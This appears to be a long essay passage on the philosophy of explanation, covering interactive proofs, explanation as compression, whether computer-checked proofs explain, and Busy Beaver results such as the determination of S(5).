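Interactive proofs apply only to formal claims. To prove that a bridge is safe, someone would first have to turn "safe" into a precise statement about a model of the bridge, and the proof would not show that the model fits the real bridge. Debate allows less formal questions, but only by letting human judgements determine the right answer.

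The prover must also be able to compute the answers. In IP = PSPACE, the prover can take exponential time, which no real machine has for large problems. Lechner and colleagues argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems, and that its advantage over people may lie more in what it has learned about the world. A system that recognises a good treatment from experience might be right but have no computation it could use to prove it.

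The verifier learns only one bit, that the claim is true, which is no help with the next problem. Someone who has accepted a thousand pairs of graphs as different is no better at comparing the next pair. By contrast, someone who understands why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing can apply the same reasoning to any board with unequal numbers of black and white squares.

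One reply is that a decision often needs only a single bit. In one of Chiesa and colleagues' examples, an employer has to know whether someone is fit to work at heights but should not see the medical records behind the answer, so an explanation would reveal too much. Several yes-or-no answers can also guide a series of decisions. A player in a won position who could ask a prover whether each legal move preserves the win, and check the answers, would never throw the win away. But the player would need the prover again at every turn of every new game.

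## Whether scientific explanation is compression

People who understand a result, unlike a verifier who has only checked it, can work out many other facts from the few they remember. Some philosophers define explanation as deriving many facts from a few. If they are right, theorems about shortest programs are also theorems about explanation.

### Deriving much from little

In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman proposed that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. One of his examples was the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as molecules that obey Newton's laws. Before this theory, people had to accept as separate facts that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure and that light gases diffuse faster than heavy ones. The theory derives both from the same laws that govern planets and pendulums.

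Counting facts proved difficult, because "and" can join any two laws into one. In papers published in 1981 and 1989, Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in, such as "add up the forces on the body, divide by its mass to get the acceleration, and calculate the path". The same pattern works for a planet and a cannonball. For Kitcher, the best explanations come from the set that yields the most accepted facts with the fewest patterns. He also required patterns to be restrictive, which rules out "God wills it, and whatever God wills happens" as an explanation because it fits every fact.

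In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length, a method for choosing between hypotheses about numerical data. It uses a two-part code, which describes a hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis, and picks the hypothesis with the shortest total description. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this total length is computable, because the user fixes the code in advance instead of searching through all programs.

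Suppose someone hangs one to ten equal weights on a spring and measures its length in tenths of a millimetre:

132, 207, 291, 370, 446, 533, 609, 692, 768, 851

Each reading is a whole number below 1,024 and takes 10 bits, so the raw list takes 100 bits. But with x weights, the length is always close to 50 + 80x. The differences between the readings and this line, called residuals, all lie between −4 and 3, so they take 3 bits each. The numbers 50 and 80 take 10 bits each, and another 8 bits record the degree of the curve and the number of bits per residual.

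| Description | Bits for the curve | Bits for readings or residuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Straight line | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Quadratic | 38 | 30 | 68 |
| Polynomial of degree 9 | 108 | 0 | 108 |

The quadratic has an extra coefficient but can't shrink the residuals enough to save a bit on each. The polynomial of degree 9 passes through all ten points, but there are 2^100 possible lists and each needs a different polynomial, so a code that uses the same number of bits for every polynomial needs 100 bits for the coefficients. Grünwald notes in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that the set of high-degree polynomials is complex as a whole, although a single member such as x^9 can be very simple.

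The shortest description also predicts best here. For an eleventh weight, the line predicts a length of 930, while the polynomial predicts 2,999 because it fits every small measurement error as if it were part of the law.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, applies the same idea to people. On his account, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. He contrasts a logician with a fellow graduate student who memorised a long proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. The logician remembers a few main points and some general methods, and reconstructs the rest.

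Wilkenfeld's definition counts only what people can do with their own minds, so someone who merely knows which button starts a program, or whom to ask, doesn't count as understanding much, however good the answers are. But a scientist who needs a computer for the exact figures can still understand a theory well enough to estimate them.

Wilkenfeld also argues that our understanding of a thing must be simpler than the thing itself, because the world is too complicated to fit in anyone's head. This seems right, but it implies only that any understanding we have is short, not that every complicated result has a short representation from which a person could generate what they need to know.

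### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A file compressor can cut the text of a novel to less than half its size by replacing repeated passages with pointers to earlier ones and giving common characters shorter codes. The compressed file contains every word of the novel but doesn't help anyone understand the plot.

Better compression would make an explanation harder to follow. If a shortest program had any regularity worth exploiting, we could use it to write a shorter one. A maximally compressed description is therefore itself incompressible, as the lecture slides *Randomness and Algorithmic Information* note, and to a reader it would look like a record of coin tosses. Explanations that people can follow repeat names, define terms and give examples, and a compressor would remove most of this. The shortest program may also take far too long to run, as Bennett's work on logical depth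 shows.

A smaller example comes from logic, where the Sheffer stroke, p|q, means "not both p and q" and can replace all the usual connectives. "Not p" becomes p|p, and "p or q" becomes (p|p)|(q|q). The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected in 1993 that a logic with only this connective is more unified than the ordinary kind but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld answers that most people could only memorise proofs in such a system, so for them it compresses nothing. He says the same about storing a proof as patterns of symbols, which suits a computer but not a person.

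These replies save his account by making compression depend on the reader. In Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, the difference between two readers is treated as a constant and ignored.

The direction of explanation is another difficulty. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole ten metres high casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. The pole's height helps explain the shadow's length. We can also calculate the height from the shadow with a formula just as short, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres high.

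Kitcher answered that we already explain the sizes of objects by how they were made, and that we need this pattern for poles that stand in the dark, so deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding conclusions. Eric Barnes replied in 1992 that this answer fails for Newtonian mechanics. We can derive a planet's future positions from its present one with one pattern, and its past positions with an equally economical pattern, but its present position doesn't explain its past ones.

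Brevity can be a clue to the direction of causation when there are many cases to compare. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, base a method on Kolmogorov complexity, which they replace in practice with measures that a computer can calculate. Roughly, if we observe many flagpoles at different times, their heights are unrelated to the sun's positions, so describing the two together is no shorter than describing them separately. Shadows are long when the sun is low, so separate descriptions of the shadows and the sun's positions would repeat information. This suggests that the heights and the sun's position are the causes. The inference assumes that unconnected causes share no information, and even when it succeeds, brevity is only evidence of the causal direction.

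James Woodward's causal account of explanation, which he set out most fully in 2003, holds that an explanation should show what would happen if someone intervened. Sawing two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow by about three and a half metres, but shining a lamp on the end of the shadow would not shorten the pole. Similarly, a falling barometer is a brief and reliable sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A short program could predict storms from barometer readings, but we couldn't tell from its length that tampering with the barometer doesn't change the weather.

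Wilkenfeld thinks causal knowledge usually helps understanding because it is general and therefore compresses well, but that understanding doesn't require it. Mathematics has no causes, and part of understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is knowing that it led to the First World War, which is an effect rather than a cause. He concedes that if "why" means "what caused it", only causal information will do. This concession matters a lot when someone has to act. A doctor considering a treatment needs to know how it would affect the patient, and can't learn that from a short rule that only predicts who will recover.

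### Whether science compresses its data

Explanation is compression only if scientific laws compress observations, which McAllister (2003) denies in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*. He argues that data sets are incompressible because each reading depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern, such as friction, vibration and impurities. In his view, a law only picks out a pattern that the data fit with a certain amount of noise.

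Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, discusses one of McAllister's examples, Johann Balmer's formula from the 1880s for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The formula gives each wavelength in ångströms as 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4), where n is 3 for the first line, 4 for the next, and so on. For the first line, which is red, it gives 6562.08, and the measured value was 6562.10. The formula agreed with Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister calls this agreement impressive but says the formula is not a compression of the data, because it doesn't reproduce the measurements exactly.

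This standard for a law is too strict. A formula that accurate gives about the first 15 binary digits of each wavelength, so we need to record only the remaining digits. For the four lines that Balmer started with, the formula might take almost as many digits to state as it saves, but the saving grows with every line that fits. In the spring example, the residuals may well be incompressible, as McAllister says, but the readings as a whole are compressible.

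Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe made a similar reply in 2005, citing dozens of studies, in fields from psychiatry to protein structure, in which researchers had compressed real data with a method closely related to Rissanen's. McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered that the method still has to record a residual for every data point, so if the universe contains infinite data, the compressed version will be infinite too and will save nothing.

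Wheeler replies that nobody has shown the universe to be infinite. But the objection fails even if the universe is infinite, because the line still shortens the description of each spring reading from 10 bits to 3, however many readings there are. Each new reading can still add 3 bits that the law doesn't supply, which answers McAllister's argument that compressible data would make further experiments uninformative.

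Wheeler also suggests that the disturbances might follow from simple laws. A small region of a Rule 30 pattern can look irregular even though a short rule and a single black cell produce the whole pattern. If nature is like this, its complete history has a short description, but a scientist who sees only part of it may be unable to compress the disturbances. This is possible but speculative, and if quantum events are truly random, even the complete history has no short description. Scientists mostly use what Wheeler calls lossy laws, which leave out some detail to stay simple. The usual formula for a pendulum's period, for example, ignores friction.

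### Real patterns

A lossy law is strictly false of the data, so we need to explain how it can still be right. Dennett (1991) does this in *Real Patterns* with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. His program drew five black bars on a white background in each picture and changed some of the dots at random, more in some pictures than in others. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a list of every dot.

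If nine dots are wrong, we can state the rule for the bars and list the positions of the exceptions at 10 bits each, which takes little more than 90 bits in total. If a quarter are wrong, listing all 225 positions this way would take 2,250 bits, but an efficient code takes only about 730, so using the rule still saves some bits. If half are wrong, the rule saves none, and Dennett says the picture is then indistinguishable from pure noise.

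Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using the simple bars and allows for many errors. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide whose pattern is the true one, because the better choice depends on how much money errors lose and how much work calculation takes.

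His larger example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and is off otherwise. One can build a universal computer in this grid, and so a chess program, though it might occupy some ten trillion cells. Someone who realised that the pattern was playing chess could often guess its next move by thinking about the game, without updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The guess might be wrong if the program played badly or if a stray group of cells damaged it, but "it is protecting its queen" would still be a short and useful explanation of a very long computation.

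By Dennett's definition, a pattern can be real even if nobody can describe it, and creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns we miss. A superhuman AI could therefore be in Brown's position, with a pattern that predicts better than ours but is too complicated for us to use.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, now accepts that when a pattern accounts for much of the variation in a data set, a formula for the pattern plus a list of discrepancies is typically shorter than the raw data. But he denies that this shows which patterns are real, because any data set is the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several useful patterns in the height of the sea, including a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the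 Panama Canal. Each pattern has its own cause, and oceanographers studying one treat the others as noise.

He adds that which pattern compresses the data best depends on the noise. By changing the other causes in an experiment, we could make a bogus pattern compress the data better than the genuine one, even while the genuine cause still operated. But random noise would rarely do this by much. The chance that it would give a bogus pattern a 20-bit advantage is less than one in a million. If we arranged the other causes to produce the pattern, it would no longer be bogus, because it would have a cause. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. Even if he is right, they are not equally useful, and Jones and Brown would soon lose their money if they bet on arbitrary ones.

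### A limit from one side

A faithful explanation lets us recover the data it explains without error, so it is also a description of the data. If a program could do this recovery in the reader's place, the program and the explanation would together print the data. The explanation therefore can't be shorter than the data's Kolmogorov complexity by more than the length of that program. To replace a human reader, the program would have to include the education that the explanation relies on, so it would be long, and the limit would be loose for short data.

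Partial explanations can be much shorter than complete ones. The line for the spring takes 28 bits and gives every length to within 0.4 millimetres, while the line and residuals together take 58 bits.

A short description doesn't guarantee an explanation. The program that generates a chess endgame table is short, but reading it wouldn't tell a player why a particular move wins. Woodward's test doesn't help here, because nobody can intervene on the rules of arithmetic or chess to see what would happen if a theorem were false.

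## Proofs that explain and proofs that only verify

Nobody can intervene on arithmetic, but mathematicians still say that some proofs explain why a theorem is true, while others only verify that it is. Philosophers have tried since Aristotle to say what the difference is, and they usually test their answers on very simple theorems.

### One theorem, two proofs

The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. Mathematical induction proves this in two steps. The formula holds for n = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it holds for some number k, adding k + 1 to k(k + 1)/2 gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula for k + 1. The formula therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on.

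The other proof writes the sum out twice, once forwards and once backwards. For n = 5, the first row is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so the two rows total n(n + 1), and one row is half of that.

Induction can prove the formula only after someone has guessed it, while pairing finds it. Pairing also shows that the result depends only on the numbers being evenly spaced, because each step to the right then adds as much to the top number as it takes from the bottom one. The method therefore works for any evenly spaced numbers. For 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, every column adds up to 18, so the total is half of 4 × 18, or 36. It fails for the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, whose columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17. Induction can prove the formula for sums of squares too, but it doesn't show how to find it.

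In a formal theory, the pairing proof also needs induction, to justify adding up the columns for every n. The difference between the two proofs therefore can't simply be that one uses induction.

Some philosophers think the first proof explains the theorem. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, argues that it doesn't. The theorem can also be proved by checking that the first five numbers add up to 15 and then working both up and down from 5. If the first proof explains the theorem, the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5. If the proof from 5 explains it, the case n = 5 helps to explain the case n = 1. Explanations can't run in a circle, and Lange sees no difference between the proofs except where they start, so he concludes that neither explains the theorem.

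Alan Baker replied that the proof from 5 may explain less because it has more separate parts, as D'Alessandro reports in *Explanation in Mathematics*. Other critics deny that whatever explains a general truth must also explain each instance. Lange allows that the step from k to k + 1 might explain something narrower, namely why the formula can't hold for some numbers and fail for others. That seems right, and it means a proof can explain one aspect of a theorem without explaining the rest.

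### What makes a proof explanatory

In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof visibly depends on a property that sets an object apart from others of its kind, so that we can see how the theorem changes when we change the object. One of his examples shows that no fraction a/b equals √2. If one did, a² would equal 2b². Every square contains an even number of 2s among its prime factors, so a² has an even number of 2s and 2b² has an odd number, which means they can't be equal. The argument also works for √3 if we count 3s. It fails for √4, which is a whole number, 2.

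The pairing proof does well by this standard because we can see it fail when the spacing becomes uneven. But Steiner never said what counts as a kind of object or a suitable change. Lange counters that we can often tell whether a proof explains its theorem without considering what similar proofs would show about other objects.

Philip Kitcher proposed that we explain things by using the fewest patterns of argument that yield the most conclusions, and he meant this account to cover mathematics as well. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tested it on real closed fields, number systems that share the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers. Alfred Tarski had proved that a large class of statements, if true of the real numbers, are true of all these systems. A very economical pattern is therefore to prove such a statement for the real numbers by any available method and then transfer it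 to the other systems. But the mathematician Gregory Brumfiel excluded these proofs from his 1979 book because they "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it", except for the real numbers themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* recounts. This is also evidence against treating explanation as compression, since a specialist rejected the more economical method for failing to explain.

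In his own account, from 2014, Lange argues that many explanatory proofs use the same kind of feature that stands out in the theorem. For example, the equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, where i is the square root of −1. The non-real solutions of any polynomial equation with real coefficients come in pairs like this. We can prove this by manipulating the algebra, but Lange thinks the symmetry in the theorem comes from a symmetry in the number system, where i and −i are interchangeable. Swapping them leaves the rules of arithmetic and the real coefficients unchanged, so it turns solutions into solutions.

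Lange adds that if nothing about a theorem stands out, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof. D'Alessandro doubts this, because some facts look unremarkable until someone finds a surprising reason for them.

Sceptics hold that whether a proof explains a theorem depends on the reader. Michael Resnik and David Kushner suggested in 1987 that a proof explains only in the sense that it gives people information they happen to want. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos define an explanatory proof as one that produces understanding, which they describe as well-organised knowledge in long-term memory. On their view, the same proof can explain a theorem to an expert but not to a beginner.

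Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) tested some of these ideas in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*. They showed 38 mathematicians at Auckland and Rutgers pairs drawn from nine proofs that a certain cubic equation has no solutions other than 1 and 4. Each mathematician made 20 comparisons, choosing the proof that better explained why the statement holds, regardless of how any particular audience would receive it. The scores from the two universities correlated at 0.91, so the judgements weren't just personal taste. The judgements also count against Lange's prediction, since nothing about the equation stands out.

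But two of the proofs gave the same argument in different amounts of detail. Based on the scores, mathematicians would prefer the less detailed version about 85% of the time. So how easy a proof was to follow seems to have influenced even experts who were trying to judge only the mathematics. Their agreement may also reflect their similar training, since they were all judging an elementary problem. Although what a theorem depends on is a mathematical question, whether a proof makes this clear depends partly on the reader.

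### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Suppose some map needs five colours, and choose one with as few countries as possible. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, then restore the country and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call a configuration reducible if it can't occur in a smallest counterexample.

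Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so it would be enough to show that all such countries are reducible. Alfred Kempe thought he had done this in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken used a long list of larger configurations instead. They showed, mostly by hand, that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that each one is reducible.

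Appel and Haken's published list for the four colour theorem had 1,834 configurations, which they later reduced to fewer than 1,500. Baker gives the reduced number as 1,476 and calls the proof very unexplanatory because it considers so many cases separately. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633, but still needed a computer. The shorter proof didn't give Seymour the explanation he wanted. He wrote afterwards that he would like to know the "real" reason for the theorem, and what it is about flat maps that makes four colours enough.

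The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem changes what a proof is. He thought mathematicians could survey every earlier proof, meaning read it through and check it, but nobody could do this with the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Accepting the theorem therefore meant relying on a computer run, which he considered a kind of experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept anything a genius called Simon tells them and write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. We have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but our reasons come from experience with machines, not from mathematics.

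Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it and isn't part of what makes it a proof, so computers have changed only the means of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and on trust in whoever carried them out. These replies weaken Tymoczko's claim that the theorem introduced a new kind of mathematical knowledge, though people certainly hand over more work to machines than they once did.

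*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) connects the dispute to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a proof must be something people can recognise and reproduce. Anyone can rerun the computer's check, but nobody could realistically read all the cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof that the proof assistant Coq could check. This removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem is true, but gave no new reason why four colours are enough.

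### Why 7,825?

A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two groups, neither containing a whole triple, when n is at most 7,824, but not when n is larger.

A valid division of the first 7,824 numbers takes about a second to check. To show that none exists for 7,825, a program had to rule out more than 10^2,355 possible divisions. Heule and colleagues turned the question into a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each number, split it into a million cases, and used solvers to show that each case leads to a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte certificate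 from which anyone can rebuild the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, in which a formally verified program took 2,608 days of processor time to check a rebuilt proof.

Heule and colleagues write that, to a human reader, such a proof is "a giant heap of random information". Yet it is highly compressible, because a 19-line program generates the original formula, from which the solvers can reproduce the proof.

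The solvers' results show that once we decide which group contains 2,520, 2,304 of the numbers are in the same group in every valid division of the first 7,824. The numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are always in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are always in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², adding 7,825 to either group completes a triple.

This explains why 7,825 can't go in either group, but not why those four numbers are always divided between the groups that way, which we know only from the search. Heule and colleagues asked whether the theorem has a proof that people can read, or whether a huge division into cases is the best possible. They also conjectured that a similar limit exists for any number of groups. They wrote that the proofs for individual cases could conceivably grow so quickly that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove the general statement.

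### The Erdős discrepancy problem

A computer search also preceded the conceptual proof of a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in the 1930s about sequences in which every term is +1 or −1. Starting from the beginning of such a sequence, we can add up every term, or every second term, or every third, and so on, and stop whenever we like. The sequence's discrepancy is the furthest any of these sums gets from zero. Erdős conjectured that, whatever limit we choose, every infinite sequence of this kind has a sum further from zero than that limit.

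We can show by hand that a discrepancy of 1 is impossible for 12 terms. It would require each sum to return to zero after every second term it includes. So terms 1 and 2 would have opposite signs, as would terms 3 and 4, and each term d would be the opposite of term 2d. If term 1 is +1, then term 3 is −1, term 6 is +1, and terms 9 and 12 are both −1. The sum of terms 3, 6, 9 and 12 is then −2.

Konev and Lisitsa's *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014) uses a solver to find a sequence of 1,160 terms with discrepancy 2 and to prove that no such sequence has 1,161 terms. The proof of impossibility filled 13 gigabytes and was later reduced to 850 megabytes.

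In 2015 Terence Tao proved Erdős's conjecture for every limit. Polymath, an online collaboration, had already reduced the problem to random sequences in which term mn is the product of terms m and n. Tao showed that if such a sequence doesn't closely resemble a repeating pattern, its neighbouring terms are nearly unrelated on average, and its sums grow much as in a random walk. If it does resemble one, the sums still grow, but sometimes very slowly. In one example, term n is +1 if the last non-zero digit of n in base 3 is 1, and −1 if that digit is 2. The sums stay within 13 of zero throughout the first million terms.

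Neither result implies the other. Konev and Lisitsa's proof shows that a discrepancy of 2 becomes impossible at length 1,161, but it doesn't settle whether an infinite sequence could have a discrepancy of 3. Tao's proof rules out every finite discrepancy for infinite sequences. Every finite limit on discrepancy must therefore fail at some finite length, because otherwise we could build an infinite sequence that stays within it. But Tao's proof doesn't give the exact length for a limit of 2.

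Tao explained a more general fact rather than shortening the 13-gigabyte proof, and the proof of the exact number still depends on the search. A conceptual proof that follows a computer search may therefore leave the search's most precise result unexplained.

### Whether a checked derivation is enough

The topologist William Thurston wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves" (quoted in Bessis 2026, *The fall of the theorem economy*). In a 1994 essay, Thurston argued that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected a wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about it.

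Bessis, a mathematician, gives an example from his own work. He easily proved what he considers his second-best theorem once he had found the right definitions. One of those definitions was later key to his solution of a well-known problem. Someone who learned only that the theorem was true would have missed that definition. Yehuda Rav made a similar point in 1999 by imagining PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement is true. No such machine can exist, but Rav thought one would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians get their methods and ideas from proofs.

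In December 2026 De Toffoli and Duede went further, arguing that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, because otherwise it can't give mathematicians their own reasons for believing the theorem. Mathematicians usually say that readable proofs are reliable because someone could, in principle, formalize them, which makes the formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-made formal proofs is a reason to reconsider that ideal. By their standard, neither the 200-terabyte file nor, so far, the Lean derivation of the Riemann hypothesis is a proof. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Lean derivation, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

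Others accept a checked derivation as a proof. They can appeal to David Hilbert's definition, which Nesterov (2026) gives in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. The definition counts only formal proofs as proofs, whether or not anyone understands them. Nesterov calls it "a convenient lie" that mathematicians work this way, and knows of nobody who has submitted an article written in Hilbert's system. But proof assistants have made formal proofs practical, so people now produce proofs that fit the definition.

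Mathematicians disagree about whether some kinds of argument are valid proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a 2019 survey of nearly 100 mathematicians in which 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof as valid, but only 39% accepted a purely visual one. Over 98% accepted each of two textbook proofs, and over 98% rejected an argument that relied only on evidence from examples. Many mathematicians evidently don't require a proof to be readable throughout, and being easy to take in isn't enough to make an argument a proof.

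This dispute is partly about a word, since both sides could agree that a checked derivation is excellent evidence for a theorem but explains very little. But the choice of word affects what mathematicians get credit for. Bessis complains that his profession gives the best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems, gives no credit for definitions, and counts expository work against the people who write it. If a checked derivation counts as finished work under those rules, few mathematicians will be able to spend years explaining it without hurting their careers.

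## Busy Beaver numbers and the open problems inside tiny programs

Mathematicians studied map colourings and Pythagorean triples because they found them interesting, so these cases don't show how often a correct result lacks a simple explanation. Busy Beaver researchers instead take every computing machine of a given, very small size and ask whether each one ever stops.

### The longest run that ends

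A Turing machine has a few internal states, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an endless tape of cells that each contain 0 or 1. For each state and symbol, a table specifies either that the machine stops or that it writes a given symbol, moves the head in a given direction and enters a given state. Every run starts in state A on a tape of 0s. The Busy Beaver number S(n), which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops.

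One of the longest-running two-state machines takes six steps:

| Step | State | Reads | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Write 1, move right, enter B | 0010 |
| 2 | B | 0 | Write 1, move left, enter A | 0011 |
| 3 | A | 1 | Keep 1, move left, enter B | 0011 |
| 4 | B | 0 | Write 1, move left, enter A | 0111 |
| 5 | A | 0 | Write 1, move right, enter B | 1111 |
| 6 | B | 1 | Stop | 1111 |

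Every other two-state machine either stops within six steps or runs forever, so S(2) = 6.

S eventually outgrows every computable function. For any computable function f that never decreases, a machine can use n states to write n 1s on the tape, and a fixed number c of further states to compute f(2n + 1) and count off that many steps. It has n + c states, which is at most 2n once n reaches c, so S(2n) is greater than f(2n + 1). Because neither function decreases, S(2n) is also greater than f(2n), and S(2n + 1) is greater than f(2n + 1). S is therefore greater than f at every size from 2c on.

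Anyone who knew S(n) could find out whether a given n-state machine stops by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. Mathematicians know only five values: S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870.

### Every machine with five states

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. The machine works through a sequence of numbers that starts at 0. If a number x is divisible by 3, the next is (5x + 18)/3. If x leaves a remainder of 1, the next is (5x + 22)/3. If it leaves a remainder of 2, the machine stops. The sequence goes 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on to 12,284, the fifteenth number and the first with a remainder of 2. These fifteen lines of arithmetic replace 47 million steps, but they don't explain why a remainder of 2 takes so long to appear. If the remainders were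 random, a wait this long would happen only about once in 300 times.

To prove that no other five-state machine stops later, someone had to show that each of the others either stops no later or never stops. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever do it. Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration called bbchallenge in 2022, and most of its contributors had no academic affiliation. In spring 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, released a complete proof that the proof assistant Coq could check. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a readable version.

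There are almost 17 trillion possible five-state tables. The proof fills in each entry of a table only when the machine first needs it, so it doesn't treat machines as different if they differ only in entries they never use. It also skips tables that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines:

| How the proof handles them | Machines |
|---|---|
| Runs them until they stop or begin to loop | 175,373,810 |
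| Tracks only short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Three other automatic methods | 6,617 |
| Runs them for longer until they stop | 183 |
| Reduces them to machines already covered | 24 |
| Gives each an individual proof | 13 |

A looping machine returns to an earlier arrangement of tape, head and state, possibly shifted along the tape. The other automatic methods for proving that a machine never stops use a kind of coarse-graining. They look for a set of arrangements that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and that contains no arrangement where it stops. For example, if a machine stops only on reading 0 in state E, it is enough to show that it always reads 1 in state E. We can often show this without knowing the rest of the tape.

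The first two methods cover 99.996% of the machines, so a tiny program nearly always has a routine explanation of why it stops or doesn't, partly because most tiny programs do very little. That explanation covers only whether the program stops, and a machine that provably never stops may still produce a pattern that nobody can summarise. The figure of 13 depends partly on how difficult the machines are and partly on when contributors stopped inventing new methods, which they did once few machines were left.

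### The thirteen exceptions

In 2003, the programmer Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published a program that left 43 five-state machines undecided. All 13 exceptions were either on his list or among those he said he had solved by hand. One of them, Skelet #10, has a surprisingly simple explanation.

Its tape contains two counters that meet in the middle, and both write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers. Moving outward from the middle, the digits of the left counter are worth 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, and those of the right counter are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on:

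| Number | Left counter | Right counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 01 |
| 3 | 110 | 001 |
| 4 | 111 | 101 |
| 5 | 1100 | 0001 |
| 6 | 1101 | 1001 |
| 7 | 1111 | 0101 |
| 8 | 11000 | 00001 |

On the tape, each digit of the left counter takes two cells, 10 for a 1 and 00 for a 0. On each trip, the head adds 1 to the right counter and then 1 to the left. Tracing the instructions backwards shows that the machine stops only if the two digits nearest the middle are both 0 between these additions. When the count goes from 3 to 4, the left counter still shows 110 and the right already shows 101, so the two digits are 0 and 1. From 4 to 5 they are 1 and 0. They are never both 0 if the counters were equal at the start of the trip. Each trip adds 1 to both counters, so they stay equal and the machine runs forever.

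Other machines among the 13 exceptions so far have a proof but no explanation that a person can easily follow. Skelet #17 uses a disguised form of Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. It needed its own article, and its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long. Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it begins to loop. The August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that the researcher Shawn Ligocki thinks there is no simple way to restate what would make either machine stop.

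### Antihydra and the six-state frontier

S(6) is at least the running time of a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed that machine as the record at the end of October 2026. It runs for more steps than the value of a tower of exponents made of 2s, where the number of 2s is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 2s.

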